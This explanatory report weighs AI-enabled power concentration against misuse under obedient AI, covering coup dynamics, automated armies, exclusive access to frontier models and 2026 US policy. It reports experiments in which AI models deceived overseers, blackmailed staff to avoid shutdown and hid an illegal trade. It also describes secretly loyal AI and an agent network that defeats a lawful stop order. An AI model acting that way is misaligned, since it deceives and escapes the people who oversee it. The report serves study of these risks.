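# Power concentration versus misuse as the leading risk from obedient AI

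## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Power concentration and misuse are two ways people could cause a catastrophe with artificial intelligence (AI). A small group might use AI to take control of a country or to make its existing control permanent. Terrorists might use AI to build a weapon and kill a great many people. At least one prominent researcher and the head of one leading AI company think the seizure of power is the greater danger. In its conditional form, the claim is that if AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want, the greatest danger is a small group using AI to rule, through a coup, a seizure by company insiders or a state that no longer needs its citizens.

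Power concentration is a fairly new subject in the discussion of catastrophic AI risk. Much of that discussion has dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems escaping human control, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) observes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, gives one of the fuller accounts of the danger from powerful people. It examines how a small group could illegally seize state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters.

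### The terms

Obedient AI here means AI that reliably does what its controllers intend, whether or not their aims are good. An obedient drone fleet would guard the parliament or arrest its members, whichever a general ordered. If a system told to cut a hospital's costs did so by turning patients away, it might be following its instructions to the letter, but it would not be obedient in this sense unless its controllers intended that.

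Controllers are the people who decide how to train an AI system, what rules it follows and who may use it. The executives of the company that builds a model are the clearest example, and a president who commands an automated army is another. Someone typing questions into a chatbot is only a user, because the company has already set the limits on what the chatbot will do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, make this distinction less clear because whoever downloads one becomes the controller of that copy.

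Power concentration means a small group of people gaining large, unchecked power over everyone else with the help of AI. Examples would be a head of state who replaced soldiers with machines that answered only to him and then ignored the courts, or a company that grew rich enough to dictate to governments. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use a stricter definition for extreme cases. AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, they must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, uses a still stricter definition in *Extreme power concentration*. It has in mind a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, so it treats a successful coup in one country as a step towards that outcome.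 The choice of definition affects any ranking of risks, because a stricter definition describes a worse but less likely outcome.

Misuse covers terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to cause mass casualties. The standard example is a biological attack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that an AI system could guide someone with a science degree, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon.

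A coup carried out with AI is also a misuse of AI in the ordinary sense, and Amodei uses the word for both, writing of misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. They should be kept apart because they differ in who acts and what the actors want. Amodei explains that a person who seizes power has to overcome everyone else, so the actors to watch are the strongest ones and those closest to the AI. Destruction requires less of the attacker where attack is much easier than defence, and the threat there comes from small actors because they are the most numerous.

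Some cases have features of both risks, and this report classifies them by the actor's aim. If a technician at an AI company used an unreleased model to start an epidemic, that would count as misuse because the aim is destruction, even though the technician is an insider. Hackers who captured a country's military AI and installed themselves as its government would be outsiders, but this would count as power concentration because they aim to rule.

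### What obedience removes and what it leaves

Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to do what a person wants "alignment". Many fear that failing to solve it could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Assuming obedience rules out that outcome by definition, because a system that overthrew its controllers would not be obedient. But the assumption does not limit what the controllers themselves may want. In *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed Tom Davidson, the lead author of the Forethought report, and pointed out that a president who wanted an army of loyal machines would need exactly the technology that alignment researchers are trying to build. Solving alignment would therefore not stop such a president, and might help him.

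Davidson answers that a president who knew the AI systems were unreliable would be unwise to give them control of the army, so open doubt about alignment protects against coups. But a president who wrongly believed they were loyal might go ahead anyway, and they could later push him aside. A coup attempt therefore requires only that the plotters trust the AI, while whether they keep power depends on that trust being justified. The assumption of obedience covers the case where it is justified.

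The assumption of obedience also rules out some misuse. If a company intends its model to refuse all help with bioweapons, and the model reliably does what the company intends, a terrorist who asks for help will be refused. Strictly speaking, a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules) is a failure of obedience. Misuse is still possible if the controllers set careless rules, the user hides the purpose of an innocent-looking request, or the terrorist obtains an open-weight or stolen model and so becomes its controller. Amodei makes a looser supposition, in which the AI does what humans want and people all over the world can rent it, and this leaves far more room for terrorists. A strict reading of obedience therefore makes misuse a smaller risk before the comparison with power concentration begins. The fair reading includes jailbreaks, since the question is which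 human aims are most dangerous once AI no longer pursues aims of its own.

Current models do not fully meet the condition on either reading. Barak, who has ties to Harvard and OpenAI, lists dishonesty, disobeying instructions and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) among their faults. In one lab experiment that Amodei describes, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. In another, Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

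How far these failures count against the assumption is disputed. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment with developers' intentions is basically happening, though he says he is fairly but not fully convinced. He points to an experiment in which a simulated trading agent, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade and hid it. The rate of this conduct fell to nearly 0% when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. To him, the agent looks like a subordinate guessing what the boss wants. Barak agrees that today's failures stay close to the task and show no sign of a hidden long-term goal. Models misread an instruction or pursue it too eagerly. He adds that scheming could still emerge in more capable systems, and that even today's kind of failure could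 do extreme harm in high-stakes settings.

The claim is conditional on AI being obedient. A reader who expects AI takeover can therefore fully accept it and still think takeover is the more urgent problem.

### The argument in five steps

The case for ranking power concentration above misuse rests on five claims:

1. Seizing power needs fewer people. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI that does the same work without refusing takes that restraint away.
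2. Insiders get the best AI first. Companies already use some models that they have not released to the public, so the people who run an AI project can have abilities that their opponents lack.
3. Safeguards bind outsiders more than controllers. A company can train its model to refuse a terrorist and can screen what the model writes. The people who installed those protections can usually remove them.
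4. Power-seekers are more common than mass killers. Very many people want more power and some of them run governments and companies, whereas few people want to see everyone dead.
5. The harm lasts longer. Survivors of an attack can rebuild, but a regime that no longer needs its subjects might never have to give way.

Davidson and colleagues base their account of coups on three risk factors: AI openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. All three belong under the claims about people and access.

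The claims about people, access, safeguards and motives concern how likely each disaster is, and the claim about duration concerns how bad it would be. Power concentration is the larger risk if its probability multiplied by its harm is greater than the same product for misuse. If a mass-casualty attack were three times as likely as a lasting seizure of power, the seizure would have to be more than three times as harmful to be the larger risk. So even if would-be mass killers proved to be numerous, a defender of the argument could still say that the harm from a seizure of power would last longer. The argument depends more on the claim that seizing power will need fewer people, because a plotter who still needs thousands of willing helpers faces the same obstacle as past plotters, however good his AI is.

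Advocates often add that the problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours, for example, knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce it. This is a separate claim, because neglect is evidence about where one more researcher or dollar might do the most good, not about which danger is larger. An extra researcher or dollar can do more good on a smaller risk that nobody is working on.

### Who ranks what

Few authors compare the two dangers directly. Amodei's comparison is the clearest and the closest to the conditional form of the claim. He supposes that the problem of AI acting on its own has gone away, discusses terrorists and lone killers, and then writes that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about the use of AI to wield or seize power. He still sees a serious risk of a major biological attack, with deaths possibly in the millions. His idea of seizing power includes repression by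 existing autocracies and the conquest of one country by another, as well as coups. The Chinese Communist Party comes first among the actors who worry him, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and lastly AI companies. He concedes that including AI companies is awkward for a man in his job, and readers may reasonably discount their place in the order.

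Davidson reached a similar ranking in a different way. When he presented *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025, he called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected, but he did not compare it with terrorism. He did so four months later, when Filan asked how coups rank among the dangers of AI. He answered "Maybe second behind AI takeover" on importance, and first as a place to put additional effort, given how neglected they are. He ranked them above both bioterrorism and cyber misuse. Asked whether coups were worse than terrorism or more likely, he warned that he had not thought about the comparison in depth, then gave reasons that match most of the five claims: the number of people who want power, their access to AI, and how long they could keep power.

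Other writers who take power concentration seriously do not rank it against misuse. 80,000 Hours puts it in the highest-priority group of world problems but rates AI takeover highest, and says that concentrated power might lower the risk of bioweapons. Stead and Hobbs call it important and neglected. Barak is "particularly concerned" about it, but if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, he expects a "hot mess" produced by a combination of many causes. Garriga-Alonso lists a permanent "God-Emperor" and bioterrorism, in no particular order, among the problems to tackle next, though in discussing jailbreaks he says he doesn't think misuse is so bad.

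In one survey, however, AI experts rated weapons and cyberattacks slightly above power centralization. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On a five-point scale of severity over the next five years, weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 and power centralization 3.47. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of catastrophe and power centralization 18.0%, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. When each expert picked three top concerns, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralization (23.5%).

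That is close to a tie, and the categories fit the present question only loosely. The experts were not assuming obedient AI, their "weapons" category can include armies as well as terrorists, and their "power centralization" category includes the unfair sharing of AI's economic benefits. The scale is a bigger problem. Its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and also includes "authoritarian lock-in", though Saeri and colleagues wonder whether lock-in belongs nearer to 100 million deaths. Experts judging five years of harm on that scale could hardly indicate that one kind of catastrophe might continue for generations after the other had ended.

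## Why might seizing power no longer need many people?

How much a plotter would gain from AI that does not refuse orders depends on what he currently needs people to do, both during a coup and afterwards.

### How a minority of soldiers can win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why about half of coups fail. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), explains why Singh rejects two earlier accounts of coups. Singh disagrees with writers who compared a coup to a battle, which the more skilful side wins, because both sides want to rule the country intact, so the losers usually surrender or flee once the other side gains the upper hand. He also disagrees with those who compared it to a violent election,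 in which officers back the cause they prefer, because most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side that looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their men.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by doing what the others do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that soldiers may hate the government before a coup, but nobody rebels because each expects the others to arrest anyone who does. The plotter has to convince them that he has already won. He occupies a few important buildings, captures a radio station and announces that the senior generals support him, which is easier to believe than a claim that the whole country does. If nobody contradicts him, people take the silence as confirmation. Some plotters call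 the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Filan found it hard to believe that a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it could not if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. But if a plotter with a tenth of the army storms the key buildings and frightens the commanders into silence, the remaining soldiers cannot safely compare views, because opposing a government that may already have won is dangerous. They can end up obeying a leader most of them dislike.

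The stronger side can lose for the same reason. According to Singh, the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to believe their soldiers would not obey, and cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

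Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh gives too little weight to loyalty. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, after some coup attempts that fit his argument poorly. In July 1944 the officers plotting against Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. That claim stopped being credible once it became clear that Hitler was alive, because everyone knew how devoted the soldiers were to him. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers had begun to think a group of rebels would win, until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review in The Strategy Bridge, makes a similar complaint about one of Singh's cases, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

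How much protection human soldiers provide depends on which side of this dispute is right. Replacing them with machines removes a fairly weak barrier if soldiers merely follow the expected winner. But if their loyalties can decide the outcome, as Orbach argues, the barrier is a strong one, and it would disappear because controllers could choose the machines' loyalties. In mature democracies a plotter faces both obstacles, since, as Davidson and colleagues point out, soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

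### Why rulers still need people afterwards

A group that wins over the army still needs other people to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not function well without the people who had stopped cooperating.

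An elected leader who is dismantling the checks on his power needs this cooperation from the start. Officials must carry out his orders, and they can delay, refuse or talk to a journalist. Supporters must be able to defend each step in public, so he needs a plausible ideology and cannot grab power too openly. Taxpayers have some leverage over him too, although a government that could fund itself from the profits of a few AI companies would depend on them less.

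### What changes when AI does the work

Davidson and colleagues call AI singularly loyal when it openly obeys one leader or a small group above the law or the institution it serves. Commanders have to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty, whereas the people who train an AI system choose its loyalty, and every copy shares it. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including AI that can control robots that can fully replace soldiers.

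One military scenario begins with rising tension between two powers. Officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. There is great pressure to deploy them quickly, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will therefore carry out his illegal orders, including orders that could make a coup possible, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

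The head of state can do all this openly. Davidson notes that existing drones do not check whether an order is legal before following it, and a president could present the robots as a continuation of that practice. He thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its wording would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president. A president with such an army would not need to start by shooting people. Davidson expects him to increasingly ignore the courts and the legislature, send drones to clear a protest, and jail the occasional official who refuses to go along, until everyone can see that nobody can stop him.

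In the government scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, prioritising his directives and making only minimal checks that they are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure from him. The resignations may help him, since AI can fill the vacancies. Cheap AI labour would also let him use legal powers that governments lack the staff to exercise, such as enforcing minor laws selectively against opponents. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

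If the public responds with a general strike, the ruler can replace the strikers with machines. This requires far more automation than replacing part of the army, because a strike can spread to every port, power station and hospital. A ruler who had automated only his soldiers and officials could take the capital and still face the problem that defeated the Ghanaian officers.

Finally, the ruler can also replace his own allies once AI can do their jobs. A dictator's generals and ministers have some influence over him because he would fall without them. Davidson and colleagues argue that if he no longer needed them, he could act entirely according to his own will. Allies who foresaw this would have good reason not to help him. Opponents therefore have an opening early on, while the plotter still needs generals to buy the robots and officials to install the software.

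### An example with 10% of the forces

Filan suggested that a plotter would want nearly all military AI systems to share the same loyalty. Davidson agreed that more would be better, but said 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In his example the 10% are secretly loyal, but the same reasoning applies if they are openly loyal.

Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous units, all equally powerful. The plotter of a coup uses 100 of them to occupy the parliament, the ministries and the main broadcasters, and to detain the senior commanders. The government orders the other 900 to intervene. The plotter, who also claims to be the lawful authority, orders them to stay where they are. The units' designers did not want machines taking sides in a domestic dispute, so they built them to do nothing when it is unclear who is in charge. The 900 therefore stay in their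 bases, and the plotter's 100 units only have to overcome whoever does resist, which may be some police officers and an unarmed crowd.

This plotter has an easier task than the ones Singh studied. The 900 machines stand aside because of a rule, which he may have read in advance, so he doesn't need to bluff them. He would have to bluff human officers, who stand aside because they are unsure who will win and can change their minds after a phone call or a broadcast. He can also count on his own units to obey. The Soviet plotters of 1991 lost their nerve because they doubted their troops would obey, and the rebel officers' soldiers in Tokyo deserted once the army turned against them.

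The coup is likely to fail if enough of the other 900 machines fight. If 100 of them did, they would match the plotter's force in number. Numbers are a crude guide, because 100 units in the capital may be worth more than several hundred at a distant border. Still, the example depends at least as much on the 90% doing nothing as on the 10% being loyal. With 10% loyal, the plotter probably wins if 1% resist and probably loses if 30% do.

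Designers could therefore tell the machines to defend the legislature in a crisis instead of doing nothing. But they would have to specify in advance how a machine should recognise a coup, and a clever plotter would accuse the legislature of staging one. Davidson accepts that no setting is neutral, because an automated army will have some built-in answer about whom to support. Training the machines to refuse illegal orders would help if the plotter could not retrain them. Davidson and his colleagues also propose a remote off-switch, controlled by people and independent of the AI's judgement. Loyal officers could use it to stop the 100 units, but a plotter who held it could shut down any of the 900 that resisted.

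The outcome is less certain if the other 90% are human soldiers, because both sides can then try to persuade them. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast that they had won, as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup collapsed. AI might also help a plotter persuade soldiers. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, officers hack the AI adviser that most military staff rely on and use it to tell them all at once that the coup already has broad support.

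### How automated are armies now?

Davidson and colleagues think a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, so a few battalions of machines might also be enough. But those machines would have to work without human operators, because operators could refuse to take part, and the plotter would still have to persuade them.

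The war in Ukraine gives the best recent evidence. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). In October they carried out 31,398, about four times January's total (Ганжа, *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*, UNIAN news agency, 2026). One battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of his corps' frontline logistics (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026).

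Very little of this work is fighting. In *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, Farr (2026) estimates that about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation in the units that use robots most. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) describes an assault by armed robots in which no soldiers took part, but Russian drones defeated it. Ганжа reports that the robots can already do some of their tasks on their own, including some attacks on Russian positions, which implies that people still direct the rest.

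None of this could occupy a capital without human operators. It does weaken the objection that robots will always need people to bring them fuel and ammunition, since supply is the job Ukraine has automated first. People still provide much of the other support robots need, including the common standards, communications links and repair capacity that Farr advises armies to buy before armed robots. An army that loses too many robots may also have to use people again. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armour on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). A separate count by Ukraine's General Staff is lower, at 3,213 since 2022.

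But a coup puts much less strain on machines than a war does. The Tokyo revolt lasted four days and the German one less than a day. Robots that were armed, charged and working at the start might need little attention before the coup ended, so technicians who refused to repair them would be a bigger problem for the new ruler in the months afterward than during the coup itself.

Davidson has a different doubt, that an AI company might find it very hard to keep hidden control over an automated army. He says it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing human soldiers one for one. A real automated army would probably contain hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws. A head of state would have less trouble, because they can demand obedience openly through the chain of command.

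### Could rival machines keep each other in check?

Rulers who fear their own armies often create presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies outside the army's command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin's study of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which she describes in *6+1 Questions* (2021), found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had divided their forces in this way. But counterbalancing can breed resentment in the army and provoke new coup attempts, and it makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin's book contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup in 1963 with its 1965 coup, which led to civil war.

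Whether the method would work for machines depends on why it works for people. De Bruin's evidence includes 16 case studies. Her main conclusion, according to a summary from Hamilton College, is that a second force helps mostly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for the forces to coordinate. A presidential guard, for example, may expect to lose its privileges if the army takes over. Robots have no privileges to lose, so dividing them between two ministries would achieve little unless people with something at stake commanded them or their designers built them to resist.

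Some proposals from Davidson and colleagues would keep people in the chain of command. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to assemble a large force. Alternatively, several people might have to approve any order for a large group of weapons to act together, and a court could veto it. Both arrangements would sacrifice some of the speed that makes automation attractive, and an army that feared losing a war might not accept them.

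Their other proposals divide the technology among companies. Armies could buy from several suppliers, who would use AI from several different developers. In the interview, Davidson imagines a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI would not be enough for a coup. In the example with 1,000 units, the second company's AI could disable the 100 rebels, unless its developers had also told it to do nothing in a crisis.

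Counterbalancing is less promising against a president. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and she says her book does not cover leaders who seize more power for themselves. Rulers create rival forces for their own protection. If the president commands both the army's robots and the guard's robots, dividing them does not restrain him. To restrain him, some of the robots would have to be under the command of people he could not dismiss.

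Dividing authority can also fail even when every system follows its own rules. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analyse an imaginary defence network with five AI agents. A civilian government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI program to stop. The agent that schedules computing work classifies the program as critical and makes a standby copy, which the order does not cover. Another agent, which keeps critical services running, then starts the copy. Of the 31 possible combinations of agents, 10 can defeat the order, and all 10 contain at least two agents. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, with no code or experiment, so the result shows what a set of permissions allows but not how often real systems would fail. They conclude that a computing version of counterbalancing is useful only if no single group of agents can disable every way of restoring civilian control.

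They also argue that losing control of the computers is not a coup, because officials, commanders and operators must still decide whether to comply, and someone must have the force to remove the government. This is true of armies in 2026, but Davidson and colleagues worry about a future army whose weapons would supply that force and leave few operators able to refuse.

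## Who gets the most capable AI first, and what could they do with it?

A plotter who cannot give orders to an army could instead rely on having much better AI than the people who would try to stop him. Davidson and colleagues call this exclusive access. His chances would depend mostly on how far ahead his AI is, because a government and rivals with equally good systems could use them to spot and counter his plans. He could also start before anyone has built robot soldiers or automated a ministry, since at first he would need only a data centre.

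One company or government project could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI by pulling ahead of the others, or a few people inside a leading project could keep its best systems to themselves.

### How one project could pull ahead

Most organisations already can't afford to train a leading model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson put the cost of the chips for one at hundreds of millions of dollars. He and his colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. After that expense, serving each extra customer costs very little. Competing models also do much the same things. Industries like this tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm supplies the whole market.

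Although training a frontier model (one of the most capable systems) gets about 2.5 times more expensive each year, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold, according to Davidson and colleagues. Poorer groups can therefore often match a leading model a year or two later.

The number of leading companies has not changed so far. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. The same three had a clear lead in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The field behind them has become more crowded. Davidson and colleagues found that more than twenty groups produced the most expensive models trained since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

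They still expect the number of leaders to shrink, partly because progress could speed up once AI does AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. If the human total grew by 4% a year, AI's would grow by at least 2,000%. This hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of research, but once its share rivals the human one, total effort would grow at roughly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning and simulation, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

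The first company to automate AI research would get this speed-up before its competitors. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, whose text was barely coherent, from ChatGPT, so a competitor four months behind could have AI that is less capable by a similar margin. The same estimate leaves a 60% chance that software alone would bring less than three years of progress, although extra chips could make up some of the difference.

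A government could also create a single leader by merging the leading AI projects. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Davidson and colleagues think officials might want one to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and rival states. They think a merger could produce a lead of many years, far longer than any company has had, because it would remove the closest competitors.

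### How a few people could keep the best systems to themselves

Companies use their newest models before anyone else can. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect more of this private use. They argue that AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate their work gains more by using the model than by selling it. It may also prefer not to reveal the model to competitors. They suggest that companies might never release some of the most capable systems to the public.

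Private use does not by itself give one person an advantage. In 2025 many employees at AI companies could use versions of the models that had not been trained to refuse requests, so an executive had no better tools than hundreds of his staff. Davidson and colleagues expect this to change as the models become more dangerous. A company would then have good reasons to restrict its employees' access, but the chief executive could insist on unmonitored access for himself, perhaps by arguing that he would get more done. A head of state could demand the same by citing national security.

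Automation would also remove many of the people who might object. Davidson points out that hundreds of people work on a model such as GPT-5, so anyone trying to make it serve a small group would risk one of them noticing and reporting it. If AI systems that follow instructions replaced those researchers, one person at the top could decide what the next model would be like without anyone else's agreement. Robots would bring the same change to an army, but it might happen sooner at AI companies, because they know their own work best and have the most to gain from automating it.

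The risk of power concentration depends on how the company automates its work. Davidson describes a safer arrangement in which AI takes over team by team, with people still overseeing each team and no one able to interfere with the whole system. Competition also reduces the risk, because a company with two close rivals loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself. A single national project would have no customers and so would lack that incentive to share.

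### How much work could one person command?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours the average American worker works, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers.

Their notes give a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion workers, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a human brain. They use estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a ten-thousandfold difference, and assume that AI will be as efficient as the brain. The figure of 1 to 10 billion copies comes from the favourable end of the range. The table shows the steps in between for the same amount of hardware.

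| Operations per second for each copy | Copies the project could run | Copies on 1% of its computing | Workers matched by that 1%, at five times human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 10,000 | 50,000 |

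Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Davidson supposed that a leading company could run hundreds of millions of copies of its model on the computers it had used to develop it. He said that a company leader who quietly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million very able people working on how to seize power.

If the estimated number of copies is ten times too high, 1% of the computing power would give him 100,000 planners instead of a million. He could get back to a million by taking 10%, but his colleagues would be far more likely to notice. Even the 10,000 copies in the bottom row would probably be a larger planning staff than any plotter in history has had, so the argument holds even if the estimate is much too high.

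The argument depends more on how good the copies are. Davidson assumes they match or beat the best human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power. If the copies were poor judges of whether a general would stay loyal, adding more might not help, because copies of one model share its training and may all make the same mistake, whereas a million people would disagree with one another. Planning also has limits. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed because they doubted their troops, and more planners would not have made the troops more willing.

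Research is easier to divide among many workers than coup planning is. About 20 million full-time workers do research and development worldwide. In the middle row, the whole project would match 500 million workers, 25 times as many. If that estimate were ten times too high, the project would still match two and a half times the current research workforce. In the bottom row, it would match only a quarter of that workforce, but that could still be more people than work in any one field.

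### What could they do with it?

The most direct use would be to design weapons. Davidson calls this "self-built hard power", meaning the group creates its own armed force instead of capturing the existing one. AI systems could develop the weapons without human engineers, who might alert the authorities. He compares this with earlier military advantages, such as the longbow at Agincourt and the industrial technology behind the British Empire. But those helped one country defeat another, and Davidson accepts that it would be new for a group to develop such weapons quickly inside a country and use them against its own government.

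The group would still have to build what it had designed. That takes factories, materials and time, and is much easier for others to notice than computation. Davidson and colleagues therefore want close oversight of any automated factory that could quickly switch from making ordinary drones and robots to making weapons.

The group might not need to build anything if it could hack existing weapons. If an army relied on autonomous weapons, people with far better hacking abilities than its defenders could disable some of the weapons and take control of others. This depends on armies first deploying such weapons widely, which they had not done by late 2026.

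An AI could give political advice without factories or robots. A leader could ask it which alliances to make, how to win an election by a landslide or where a constitution's safeguards are weakest. Davidson and colleagues are unsure how much better AI would be at this than people. They recommend making such abilities publicly available wherever possible, because a politician gains little from an adviser that every opponent also has.

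Terrorists would want some of the same help, especially with weapons and hacking. But they would have to wait for a company to release the model or for someone to steal it, while an executive at the company could start using it the day it was ready.

### How access worked in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could discover and exploit software flaws without human help. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests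 to a weaker model.

Glasswing followed advice that Davidson and colleagues had given a year earlier, that companies should share hacking abilities first with the people who protect critical systems and that several parties should monitor how those people use them. It was also far from the extreme case they fear, since many organisations had the model, including a direct competitor, and the public got a restricted version after about two months. But Anthropic chose which organisations got early access, and its own staff had the model before they did.

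The US government soon claimed a share of that control. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the security agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme around it (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Companies can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and give the government access to it up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

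The order also rules out any mandatory licence. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but it left the whole public without access until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told the government who they were. The government approved a wider release on July 8.

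The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system, as does the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit and notes that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have extended them to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

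In October the government still had not published its scheme. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in the legal magazine Lawfare, that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote, Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. This is only a hypothetical, but it would give one political party exclusive access, and under unpublished rules the other party might never find out.

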